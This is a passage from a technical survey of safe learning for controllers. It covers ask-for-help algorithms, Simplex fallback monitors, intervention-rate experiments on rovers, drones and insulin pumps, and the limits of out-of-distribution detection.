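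The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most (1 − β)/(c·w), where w is the initial probability of the true world and c is the twin's probability relative to it. If w is one in a million and c is 0.01, guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 1 per cent requires β to be within 10⁻¹⁰ of 1. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act alone at first would greatly raise w before the agent takes over.

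In the long run, the agent earns at least as much as the mentor would from the same position, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. There is no finite rate for either result, so the agent might still ask on most of its first billion steps. The method also treats good and bad novelties alike, so it would avoid causing an unprecedented medical cure just as it would avoid causing an unprecedented explosion. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the calculation is intractable unless the list of worlds is very simple.

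### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove explicit rates for an agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who then chooses the action. An action's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that step, given that none has happened yet, so the chance of getting through all T steps is the product of the payoffs.

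Most learning theory adds up payoffs and requires only that the average loss per step go to zero, which isn't enough when a mistake can be catastrophic. An agent that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, but if each mistake carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, its probability of surviving is 0.37. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's chance of getting through the whole run minus the agent's. They require both this difference and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to go to zero as the number of steps grows.

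The agent never sees a payoff, since in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's choices, so it needs some way to apply them to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalisation", which means that for any inputs x and x′,

|payoff at x of the mentor's action for x − payoff at x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖.

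Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as asking again. The risk grows with the distance between the two situations, at rate L.

### Why asking occasionally can fail

Plaut and colleagues prove that even with this assumption, if the number of requests grows more slowly than the number of steps, there are environments in which the agent's regret approaches 1. In these environments, the agent is almost certain not to survive, even though the mentor is certain to.

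The proof builds such an environment. Suppose inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, L = 1, and the run lasts a million steps. The proof divides the range of inputs into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other is also safe at the edges of the section, but its risk rises to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. A separate coin toss for each section decides which action is perfectly safe, so asking in one section reveals nothing about the others.

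An agent that asks 1,000 times still has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It will make about 450,000 wrong choices. None of them is very dangerous, and their average risk is 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving them all is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections must grow faster than the number of requests but more slowly than the number of steps. With a million sections, each wrong choice would do so little harm that an agent that was always wrong would still have at least a 61 per cent chance of surviving.

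### Asking for help when far from past answers

The environment in that proof requires a mentor whose choices follow no pattern. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set with a finite VC dimension, and that the inputs are not too concentrated in any one place. (An adversary may choose the inputs freely if the set satisfies a stricter condition, finite Littlestone dimension.) With two possible actions, their algorithm works as follows:

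1. It replaces the set of policies by a finite list that approximates it, and gives each policy on the list a weight.
2. Now and then, at random, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. On other steps it draws a policy at random according to the weights, and looks up the action that policy recommends.
4. It measures the distance to the nearest earlier input for which the mentor, asked because that input was unfamiliar, chose the same action. If the distance is above a threshold, it asks the mentor and records the answer. Otherwise it acts.

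The weights limit how often the agent differs from the mentor, and the distance check limits the loss from each difference to L times the threshold. As T grows, the threshold shrinks fast enough that the number of differences multiplied by the loss from each goes to zero.

For inputs described by n numbers, the regret is at most T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of requests is at most T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) later lowered the limit on requests to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The table shows these limits for a run of a million steps.

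| Numbers describing an input (n) | Steps with a request, 2024 | Added risk of catastrophe, 2024 | Steps with a request, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% | 10% |
| 5 | 53% | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% | 53% |

With one variable, the agent soon becomes fairly independent. With ten, it asks the mentor for help on most steps, and the guarantee allows the risk of catastrophe to be 52 percentage points higher than the mentor's. The results would be even worse for the drone, which has twelve variables.

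This is because the agent needs a past answer near every input it may meet, and the number of answers required grows exponentially with n, as does the size of the grids used for reachability. A longer run helps very little. With n = 10, the newer limit would fall to 10 per cent of steps only after 10²² steps, or about 30 trillion years at ten steps a second.

Computing power is another obstacle. For n = 1 and a million steps, the finite list can contain up to 410,000^d policies, where d is the VC dimension. For d = 3, that limit is about 7 × 10¹⁶.

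### When a mistake changes everything that follows

In the model so far, the agent and the mentor face the same inputs, and the agent only has to survive. In the 2025 paper, actions determine which states come next, and the agent also has to earn rewards. The paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward, and nothing in the starting state shows which is which. No agent can do well here without help or prior knowledge.

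The definition of success matters a lot in such a problem. Once an agent enters Hell, all its actions are equally good, so by some definitions it is performing perfectly. Plaut and colleagues say that Cohen and Hutter's result on rewards uses a definition of this kind, since it compares the agent with a mentor who starts from wherever the agent has ended up. Plaut and colleagues define regret by comparing the agent's rewards with those of a mentor who made all the decisions from the beginning.

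The proof starts with an ordinary learning algorithm that receives the right answer at every step, then shows that the algorithm still works when it receives answers only at random steps. If it receives one answer in 100, the limit on its mistakes rises by a factor of about 100. Finally, adding the distance check turns this into an algorithm that avoids catastrophe.

The last stage needs no change to the algorithm. The theorem on avoiding catastrophe holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, so one can choose payoffs that measure how the agent's actions affect where it goes next. If the total regret is small for all of these, the agent's states and rewards stay statistically close to what the mentor's would have been. The regret in reward over the whole run is at most T + 1 times the regret for catastrophe, so it grows more slowly than T, but only slightly so if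 n is large.

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It learns only by asking, and they expect that starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of requests.

### Learning without a mentor

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) consider an agent that cannot ask for help. At each step, it either abstains or follows an existing policy that works well on familiar inputs. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for acting changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and it is positive at a central point that represents the most familiar input. The agent learns nothing about an input on which it abstains.

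They prove two limits. One concerns agents that try things out before they know anything, as many standard algorithms do. Suppose the chance that an input lies further than r from the centre is 1/r for every r above 1. Half of all inputs are within a distance of 2, but very distant ones are common enough to make the average distance infinite. If acting earns 1 − L × distance, an agent that acts on its first step whatever the input has an infinite expected loss. So does an agent that acts with a fixed positive probability whatever the input.

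The other limit applies to cautious agents too. Suppose that a run has 1,000 steps, that every input lies at distance 1,000, and that L = 1. As far as the agent knows, acting might earn 1 every time, or it might lose 999. If the agent never acts, it may forgo 1,000 points. If it acts even once to find out, it may lose 999. If the two possibilities are equally likely, its expected regret is about 500 either way, and that regret grows in proportion to the length of the run.

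Their algorithm therefore works only where inputs near the centre do occur:

1. It draws a trusted region around the centre, a ball whose radius is the natural logarithm of T, and always abstains outside it.
2. It divides the ball into small cubes and keeps the average reward from acting in each.
3. It abstains permanently in a cube once the average is clearly negative, even after an allowance for noise and for differences within the cube.
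4. Everywhere else in the ball, it acts.

For a million steps the radius is 13.8, so if L = 1 no single action in the ball can lose much more than 14 points. These losses are tolerable while the agent learns, so inside the ball it acts until there is evidence of harm. That makes it less cautious than the monitors in the earlier sections, which act only with evidence of safety. This rule would be a poor safeguard for a car if any action in the ball could cause a crash.

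Ignoring constants, the regret is at most

(L + σ²)·T^((n+1)/(n+2))·(ln T)^(n+1) + T × (the chance that an input lies outside the ball),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. Divided by T, this goes to zero for any fixed source of inputs. But it does so slowly. With n = 1, L + σ² = 1 and a million steps, the first term is about 1.9 million, while an agent that always abstained could never have a regret above one million. The formula only becomes informative for runs of more than about 25 million steps. For the source with a 1/r chance of distant inputs, the agent also abstains on about 7 per cent of a million steps because they fall outside the ball. With n = 10, the ball would contain about 6 × 10¹⁶ cubes, so a run of a million steps could visit hardly any of them.

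Liaw and Plaut list most of these weaknesses themselves. Their algorithm needs to know L and the noise level, assumes that inputs are independent draws from one source, and does not use what it learns in one cube to judge the next. They add that no error in their model is irreparable in an absolute sense. A loss of 1,000 ruins a run of 1,000 steps but hardly matters in a run of a billion, whereas a longer run does not make up for a real death.

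### Smoothness, distance and a safe default

Whether local generalisation holds depends partly on how careful the mentor is. At 30 m/s, the car can safely coast for another half second only if it is at least 105 m from the wall, and any state from which it can no longer stop in time counts as a catastrophe. If the mentor coasts until the car is exactly 105 m away and then brakes, copying at 104.9 m what the mentor did at 105.1 m makes a crash certain. The payoff drops from 1 to 0 over 20 cm, and over even less for pairs of states that are closer together, so no value of L is large enough.

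Now suppose the mentor brakes from 110 m. The shortest distance between a state in which the mentor would coast and one in which coasting is fatal is 5 m, so local generalisation holds with L = 0.2 per metre. In this example, L is one divided by the mentor's safety margin, so an agent can safely imitate a driver who leaves room for error, but not one who brakes at the last possible moment.

Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar jump, in which the risk of cancer rises abruptly when a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. They suggest that a better encoding would treat a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot as dissimilar, and stress that the agent needs only the resulting distances. But whoever supplies those distances must already know where the jump is, which is much of what the agent was supposed to learn. Still, Plaut and colleagues prove that without some assumption of this kind, avoiding catastrophe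 can be impossible even when the mentor's policy comes from a simple set.

Both kinds of agent also need a measure of distance that reflects danger. For the car, an extra 1 m/s at 30 m/s adds 6.1 m to the stopping distance, so a measure that counts 1 m/s and 1 m as equal would underrate differences in speed. In a camera image, a child on the road may change fewer pixels than a passing cloud. The 2025 paper compares its requirement to a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, but practical detectors are far from perfect.

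Finally, the default has to be safe in every state. Scoring abstention as 0 makes sense for a drone on the ground, but not for one fifty metres up that abstains by turning off its motors. Agents with a mentor avoid this problem only if the mentor answers before the next step. A driver who needs five seconds to take over would be too slow, and people who get too many requests may stop giving good answers.

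### Worst cases and ordinary cases

An impossibility theorem shows that every agent of a certain kind has at least one bad environment, but not how common such environments are. In the environment with 10,000 sections, the mentor's correct action changes at random from one section to the next, and few human experts work like that. Likewise, the infinite expected loss requires inputs with an infinite average distance, which no sensor with a limited range can produce. A cautious engineer might still worry about a milder version, since even a finite loss can be much too large.

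The limit on requests in the positive theorems can be much higher than a particular controller needs, because it has to hold for every environment that meets the assumptions. If a delivery robot's state has ten variables but it drives the same few streets every day, most of its inputs will be close to earlier ones, and it may need to ask for help on far fewer than 53 per cent of steps.

The difference can be even larger when the mentor follows a simple rule. Suppose the mentor brakes whenever the wall is closer than some fixed distance, and the car meets walls at random distances. An agent that knows the form of this rule needs to ask only when the distance is between the longest at which the mentor has braked and the shortest at which the mentor has coasted. It never makes a mistake, and over a million steps it asks about 27 times on average. The general algorithm's limit for one-dimensional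 inputs is about 32,000 requests, even with the newer rate.

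## Experiments on how often fallbacks intervene and what that costs

Experiments can measure how often a particular controller abstains in practice. They usually report how often the system broke a safety rule, how often the fallback took over, and how well the system did its task. These figures should be read together, because a robot that never moves can avoid breaking any safety rules while failing at its task.

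The intervention rate also depends on whether researchers count runs or steps. If each run lasts 500 steps and the fallback acts for one step in every run, it intervenes in 100 per cent of runs but 0.2 per cent of steps.

### A rover and an insulin pump

In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues extended the original Simplex design in two ways. The primary controller, a neural network, regains control after an intervention, and it keeps learning during the intervention. At each step while the fallback is in control, a program simulates the action the network would have taken. If that action would have moved the system out of the recoverable region, the network receives a large penalty.

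In one test, a simulated rover had to reach a target in a field of 12 round obstacles. It could drive at 0.8 m/s and brake at 1.6 m/s², so it needed at most 20 cm to stop. The fallback braked to a standstill, turned to a random safe heading and drove that way. At full speed, the monitor switched to the fallback when the nearest obstacle was about 41 cm away. It returned control only when that distance reached 81 cm, which prevented rapid switching between the two controllers.

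The fallback rarely took over, doing so in 456 of 10,000 runs (4.6 per cent). In those runs it was in control for nearly 16 seconds on average, longer than a typical run without it, which lasted about 14 seconds.

Phan and colleagues then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting points. They ended a run as soon as the network proposed an action that would have triggered the fallback.

| Network | Runs that needed the fallback | Runs that ran out of time | Runs that reached the target |
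|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| After 20,000 updates | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| After 50,000 updates | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| After 71,000 updates | 8 | 22 | 970 |

After 50,000 updates, 57 fewer runs needed the fallback but 15 more ran out of time, perhaps because the network had learned to hesitate. The last 21,000 updates reduced both fallbacks and timeouts. Another three million steps of ordinary training helped less than the full retraining, probably because the retraining concentrated on places where the network had trouble. However, the obstacles were in the same positions in training and testing, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with that one layout.

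The other system was an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. A controller cannot remove insulin from the body, so the fallback can only switch off the pump, and the monitor has to act before an overdose. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

In 1,000 runs with the networks alone, the original network reached an unrecoverable state every time and the retrained one never did. The average score rose from 824 to 2,402, mostly because runs lasted 500 steps instead of 217. The score per step rose by only about 27 per cent.

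### Waiting before a permanent handover

The original Simplex design kept the fallback in charge until a person re-enabled the primary controller. Under that rule, the fallback would have permanently replaced the rover's original network in about one run in ten. The taxiing aircraft in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* likewise stays stopped after an alarm, even if its camera recovers a moment later.

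A latched monitor can avoid some unnecessary interventions by waiting before it switches to the fallback. Suppose a primary controller sometimes strays but usually corrects itself within a second. A monitor that latches at the first warning shuts the controller out every time it strays. If engineers know the recoverable region, the usual check already determines how long the monitor can wait.

If the engineers do not know the region, they can use conformal prediction to set a deadline for the fallback. Suppose they have recorded 99 episodes in which the machine got into trouble. For each one, they find the longest delay after the first warning at which the fallback would still have worked. By the same ranking argument as for the camera alarm, they set the deadline at the fifth shortest of these delays. If that is 1.2 seconds, the monitor waits that long and takes over only if the trouble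 persists. A controller that recovers within that time stays in control. The engineers accept a risk of up to 5 per cent per episode that the fallback starts too late.

### Training the switch

In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to act as the monitor. They gave it one point for each step on which it left the primary controller in charge, and a large penalty if the system became unsafe.

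Future points lost 0.5 per cent of their value per step, so no run could earn more than 200 points. For runs of 400 steps, the formula sets the penalty at about 1,485 points, which is still worth 200 at the last step. An unsafe run therefore cannot end with a positive score, and the best switching rule is safe if any safe rule exists. This theorem covers only the best rule, which training may not find. Miller and colleagues tested the network after each round of training and chose among the versions that had been safe.

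They compared it with a standard method that calculates every state the primary controller might reach and hands over control if any is unsafe. The table shows the share of time the primary controller was in control, averaged over 100 random simulated runs per scenario.

| Scenario | Trained switch | Reachability method |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Vehicle following a leader in circles | 56.6% | 7.4% |
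| The same with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft following a leader among buildings | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four aircraft following a leader | 46.8% | 53.8% |

Neither method broke a safety rule in these runs, although 100 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3 per cent. The older method let the primary controller act more in two scenarios, which Miller and colleagues take as a sign that their training had found a safe rule but not the best one. In the largest scenario, the trained switch took 6 milliseconds to make a decision, compared with 876 for the older method.

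Some of the extra freedom may come from relaxing the usual proof. Miller and colleagues point out that a primary controller can pass through a state from which the fallback would fail and still return safely without help. For example, at 30 m/s and 100 m from a wall, a fallback that brakes at only 3 m/s² cannot stop in time, but a driver who brakes at 5 m/s² can. A switch that has learned how this driver behaves can leave the driver in charge. If the driver then looks at a phone instead of braking, the fallback cannot prevent a crash. Unlike the usual Simplex check, a learned switch may need retraining and retesting whenever the primary controller changes.

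Using the primary controller more also does not necessarily improve performance on the task. When Miller and colleagues rewarded the car-following switch for keeping the car in its proper position, it used the primary controller only 5.6 per cent of the time. The primary controller could only accelerate fully or brake fully, so the fallback was apparently better at keeping the car in position. In such a case, a high intervention rate does not make performance worse.

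### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of keeping a learner safe. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for the fallback's action or a random safe one, projection changes it to the closest safe action, and masking lets the learner choose only from safe actions.

The researchers tested all three methods on an upright pendulum and on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane and must hover at one point. Each method used the same verified set of safe states. They ran five common learning algorithms ten times each.

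All three methods kept their learners safe throughout, while the unprotected learners still broke rules in some runs after they had stopped improving. On the drone, replacement with random safe actions earned the highest average reward of the three and intervened much less than projection. It also seemed to intervene less than masking, but that comparison is weaker because the researchers measured masking by the size of the set of actions it left available instead of by counting overrides.

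Surprisingly, projection, which makes the smallest correction to an unsafe action, did worse than substituting a random safe action. Krasowski and colleagues noticed that projection tends to leave the system at the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remain at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, the learner has almost no choice left. Small rounding errors could also leave the optimisation problem without a solution, so projection needed its own fallback.

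Both replacement and projection worked better when the learner lost some reward each time the safeguard corrected it. With this penalty, protected learners earned more reward, needed fewer corrections, and on average outscored unprotected learners.

Enforcing safety probably reduced performance little here because the tasks reward the same behaviour that the safety rules require. For example, a drone that hovers near its target is both safe and successful. Krasowski and colleagues warn that safety and performance conflict in many other tasks, and that an overcautious safeguard could leave an automated car standing at the roadside forever.

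### Blending the two controllers

A newer comparison, in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, includes harder tasks, such as a drone that flies in three dimensions and a four-legged robot on uneven ground. Its own method, AutoSafe, mixes the two controllers' commands instead of switching between them:

u = (1 − λ)·u_des + λ·u_b, where λ = (e^(p(1−m)) − 1)/(e^p − 1).

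Here m is the safety margin, which is 1 in a clearly safe state and 0 at the boundary. The fallback's share of control, λ, rises from 0 to 1 as the margin shrinks. The learner adjusts p, which controls how late that rise occurs. Halfway to the boundary, the fallback's share is 27 per cent if p = 2 but less than 1 per cent if p = 10. At the boundary the fallback has full control, as with an ordinary switch.

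The table gives the average score over five runs, with the average number of safety violations in brackets. Higher scores are better, so a negative score is better the closer it is to zero.

| Task | No safeguard | Simplex switch | Barrier filter | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 479 (74) | 385 (0) | 448 (44) | 478 (0) |
| Blood glucose | −155 (24) | −124 (0) | −143 (13) | −131 (0) |
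| Drone | 0.6 (2,437) | 17.5 (50) | 132 (877) | 741 (0) |
| Four-legged robot | 602 (1,896) | 1,881 (0.2) | 13 (17,502) | 2,015 (0) |

The plain switch lowered the score by about a fifth on the cart and pole, though its results varied widely between runs, and raised it on the other three tasks. An unprotected drone that keeps breaking the rules learns almost nothing, so in such tasks safety and performance improve together. AutoSafe has a clear lead on the drone task, but on the four-legged robot its scores and the switch's varied too much to separate the two methods.

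The switch had 50 violations on the drone, so one of the assumptions of the switching proof was false. This may be because the fallback is a linear control law and a drone's motion isn't linear. AutoSafe used the same kind of fallback without any violations, perhaps because it began correcting the drone before the drone reached the boundary. On the four-legged robot, the barrier filter did worse than no safeguard. Projection was perfectly safe in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, where it used a verified safe set, so I suspect the problem was the barrier function rather than projection itself.

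The researchers also trained AutoSafe on a real cart and pole, with a small onboard computer that chose actions 50 times a second. Over three runs the controller improved while staying safe, and the fallback's share of the command fell.

### Learners that come to depend on the fallback

A fallback can deprive a learner of feedback on its mistakes. If the learner proposes two different unsafe actions and the fallback replaces both with the same braking command, the result is the same both times, so it doesn't show which proposal was worse, or that either was bad.

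AutoSafe ran experiments on the cart and pole in which the fallback always steered the cart towards position 0, while the learner's target was at 0, 10 or 20 cm. With the target at 0, the plain switch intervened less and less as training went on. With the other two targets, the intervention rate fell at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps, and the learner's estimates of the value of its actions became much less accurate. With blending, the fallback's share continued to fall for all three targets.

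The most direct test is to remove the fallback. Phan and colleagues trained networks for a million steps to balance a pendulum, using two learning algorithms. In one version, the fallback replaced each unrecoverable action, and the network learned from the replacement as if the network had produced it. In the other, they penalized the network for the unrecoverable action, and the fallback then brought the run to a safe end.

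They then tested each network alone from 1,000 starting points. The networks trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, on average after about 15 of 500 steps. Those trained with penalties completed all 1,000 runs. Networks also failed every run when training replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones instead of the fallback's actions.

This is strong evidence of dependence, but the two versions of the training differed in more than the penalty. A penalised run ended at once and the next began from a new random state, so the penalised networks probably practised in more varied situations. Krasowski and colleagues varied only what the learner recorded, and their results agree. With replacement, performance fell when the learner recorded the safe action as its own, and the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Dependence therefore seems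 to come largely from how engineers train the learner, and they can reduce it without removing the fallback.

A controller that depends on its monitor and fallback is still safe as long as both work. But it raises the intervention rate and makes each missed detection more dangerous, because it keeps proposing actions that only the monitor stops.

### Robots that freeze in a crowd

Sometimes the fallback takes over and there is never a good moment to give control back. Suppose a robot drives along a corridor 4 m wide while two people walk towards it, each 1 m from a different wall. The error in the planner's prediction of each person's sideways position can grow by 0.5 m in either direction for every second it looks ahead. Two seconds ahead, each person could be anywhere in a band 2 m wide, and the two bands cover the whole corridor. No path is guaranteed to be free, so the robot stops.

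With only two people, the robot soon gets another chance to move, because when they are one second away the bands are only 1 m wide, with a 1 m gap between them. But in a steady crowd somebody is always two seconds away, and a planner that needs a clear path that far ahead never moves again. Trautman and Krause described this as the freezing robot problem in 2010.

Better predictions of each person are not enough, because people adjust to what is in front of them. If people walk side by side with 50 cm between them and the robot is 60 cm wide, a planner given their exact paths would still find no way through. But if the two people nearest the robot each move 5 cm aside, the robot fits.

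Trautman and Krause therefore proposed predicting the paths of the robot and the people together. The planner gives more weight to combinations of paths in which the robot and the people avoid one another, so it can choose a path that is clear only if others make some room, as people do in a busy station.

It also adds the assumption that people will step aside, which somebody reading a message may not do. A robot can limit that risk by moving slowly enough to stop before contact. Engineers often also adopt a weaker safety rule. Krasowski and colleagues explain that a system then counts as safe if other people or vehicles caused every collision it could not avoid.

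Milder forms of this caution are common in automated driving. *SafetyNet* (2021) tested a self-driving system in which a fallback layer checks a neural network's plans. In simulation, the layer reduced collisions by 95 per cent, close calls by 40 per cent and uncomfortable braking by 92 per cent. It also increased passive behaviour, such as driving too hesitantly, by 29.5 per cent. Collisions stayed close to zero even with less mature versions of the network, so most of the safety seems to have come from the fallback layer. In one simulated failure, the car was driving close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed.

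### From simulation to vehicles

In many simulations, the monitor makes its predictions with the same equations that run the simulator. Phan and colleagues' monitor, for instance, checks each command by simulating the rover for one step, and the simulated rover then moves exactly as predicted. Such a test can reveal a programming error or an overcautious rule, but not how the monitor would perform with worn brakes or a dirty sensor, unless somebody adds them to the simulator. Programmers likewise decide how much simulated pedestrians make way.

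The number of runs is a limit too. Ten thousand runs of 14 seconds amount to 39 hours of driving. If none contained an accident, the true rate could still be as high as one every 13 hours.

*A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance*, by Genin, Dietrich and colleagues, describes a watchdog for a one-fifth-scale vehicle. The primary controller combined progress, smoothness and distance from obstacles into a single score, so it sometimes accepted a small safety margin to make faster progress. The watchdog intervened only when few actions remained that could guarantee avoiding a collision. Its formally verified rules allowed for uncertainty in how both the vehicle and the obstacles would move. The team drove the real vehicle with the watchdog and also tested it in demanding simulations, where it greatly reduced collisions. Any remaining collisions would mean that the simulation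 had violated an assumption of the proof.

The fallback itself is often unverified. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) tested a Simplex switch in a simulator for one-tenth-scale racing cars. The switch eliminated all collisions for a controller that steers towards a point further along its planned path. The fallback was a cautious version of an ordinary racing program, and the researchers say that proving safety would require verifying both this program and the monitor.

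More recent work tries to reduce unnecessary interventions without slowing down the monitor. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives the monitor several fallback controllers to choose from. Engineers measure in advance how each one recovers, and the monitor uses these profiles to construct a safe region for the current situation. In three runs, a vehicle stayed within 1 m of its intended path, and the fallbacks took over only in the last sharp curve. The check took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, which fits within the 50-millisecond control period. The researchers have not yet explained why the slowest check took so much longer than the average.

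## Experiments on failures to recognise uncertain states

A monitor's proof by induction, even when valid, applies to the road only if the numbers the monitor checks match the road. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s and its sensor reads 100 m when the wall is 88 m away. Braking at 5 m/s² takes 90 m, so the monitor classifies the state as recoverable. It brakes at once, with 10 m to spare by its own calculation, and the car hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. If the distance really is 100 m but a wet road allows only 3 m/s² of braking, the car hits the wall at about 17 m/s.

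Engineers can allow for an error if they know how large it may be. The experiments below are mostly about errors whose size they did not know or had guessed wrongly.

### Rare hazards and frequent alarms

Even a monitor with low error rates can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose it checks 10,000 states, 1 per cent of them hazardous, and that it detects 95 per cent of the hazardous states but raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the safe ones. It then catches 95 of the 100 hazards but also flags 495 of the 9,900 safe states, so only 16 per cent of its 590 alarms are correct. At ten checks a second, it raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 1 per cent.

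These error rates are realistic. *OGAM* (2026) tested a monitor that tracks which objects a robot's neural network attends to while the robot follows a written instruction. Across four controllers, the monitor detected 87 to 100 per cent of failures and needlessly stopped 3 to 5 per cent of successful runs. With one controller, it stopped 58 of 67 failing runs and 3 of 63 successful ones, so 95 per cent of its stops were correct. But the researchers had reworded the robot's instructions, and this controller failed in more than half of its runs. If it failed only once in 100 runs, the same rates would give about 87 correct stops and 471 needless ones in 10,000 runs. The rates are also uncertain, since three needless stops in 63 runs are compatible with a true rate of 1 to 13 per cent.

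A second monitor that uses different sensors can reduce needless alarms. If the two monitors make independent errors and the fallback acts only when both raise an alarm, the needless alarms in the first example fall from 495 to about 25, but the missed hazards rise from 5 to about 10. Real monitors are seldom fully independent, because conditions such as fog can affect a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

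### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Neural networks are least reliable on inputs unlike their training data, so many monitors include an out-of-distribution detector. The detector has to learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) examines when out-of-distribution detection can be learned. It uses PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning theory, which asks whether enough examples will, with high probability, bring a learner close to the best possible detector. Fang proves that in some settings no algorithm can do this. One obstacle is that a fault can produce a normal reading. If the car's distance sensor freezes at 95 m, nobody can recognise the fault from that reading alone, because a working sensor gives the same reading every day.

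Fang also found practical settings in which the conditions of the impossibility theorems do not hold. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several of the negative results become positive if the number of examples required may depend on the source of the data. Uniform learnability is stricter, requiring a single number that is enough for every possible source. The positive results are of limited help to an engineer, because someone who does not know the source may not know when the detector has seen enough examples.

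Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested eight detectors on a control task in which a neural network lands a simulated spacecraft. They fitted the detectors on 30 normal flights. For each of nine kinds of fault, they then did 20 runs of 500 steps, introducing the fault a third of the way through. The table shows seven of the faults and, for each, the detector that best separated faulty steps from normal ones. The ranking score is the probability that a random faulty step looks more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each run had 334 steps left when the fault began, and a delay of 334 means that no alarm came.

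| Fault | Ranking score | Normal steps flagged when the detector catches 95% of faulty ones | Average delay before the alarm (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Sudden shift in the readings | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Every movement 2.2 times too large | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Engine command sticks | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Movements gradually become too large | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
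| Readings arrive late | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Movements too large only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

The detectors recognised noisy sensors almost perfectly. Late readings were much harder to recognise because each one looks normal, since it describes a state the spacecraft was in a moment earlier. Small faults were also harder. When movements were only 15 per cent too large, the ranking score fell from 0.927 to 0.608, and catching 95 per cent of faulty steps meant flagging 70 per cent of normal ones.

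The long delays come partly from the choice of threshold. The detector with the best average ranking score compares each movement with a learned prediction. It raised the alarm only when its error exceeded the largest error in a set of normal flights, which took 272 steps on average. A detector based on rolling statistics took 49. When every movement was 2.2 times too large, the second detector raised the alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for the first, and its ranking score was only slightly lower (0.899). It would be the better choice for a monitor that has to act in time. These results come from one simulated task, which Mittag and colleagues present as a demonstration of their benchmark.

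A careless test can make a detector look much better than it is. One of the eight detectors scored 0.90 when Mittag and colleagues compared the steps after a fault with the steps before it. But that detector's output tends to rise late in a flight even when nothing is wrong, and it scored 0.54 when the comparison was with normal flights at the same time steps. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports a similar problem in a robot benchmark where successful runs end early and failed ones continue until time runs out. Run length alone predicts failure perfectly in that benchmark, but it isn't known until the run ends. A fairer test compares only runs that are still going at the same moment.

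Such detectors are also only moderately good at predicting a robot's failures. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) measured their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures they flagged and the share of successes they did not flag. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure. In one set of tests, five standard detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.70. In another, one of the five scored between 0.63 and 0.78, depending on the tasks.

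Part of the reason may be that unfamiliar states are not always dangerous. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, trained a small network to balance a pole on a cart, then changed the gravity and the length and mass of the pole. Many of the resulting motions were very unlike those in training, yet the network often kept the pole up. On average, changing the mass hardly affected the network's balancing, but strengthening gravity did. A monitor that stopped the cart whenever its motion looked unfamiliar would often have done so needlessly. Lin, Dutta and colleagues therefore predict how close the system will come to breaking a safety rule, and raise the alarm on that basis.

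### Confidence bounds set by guesswork

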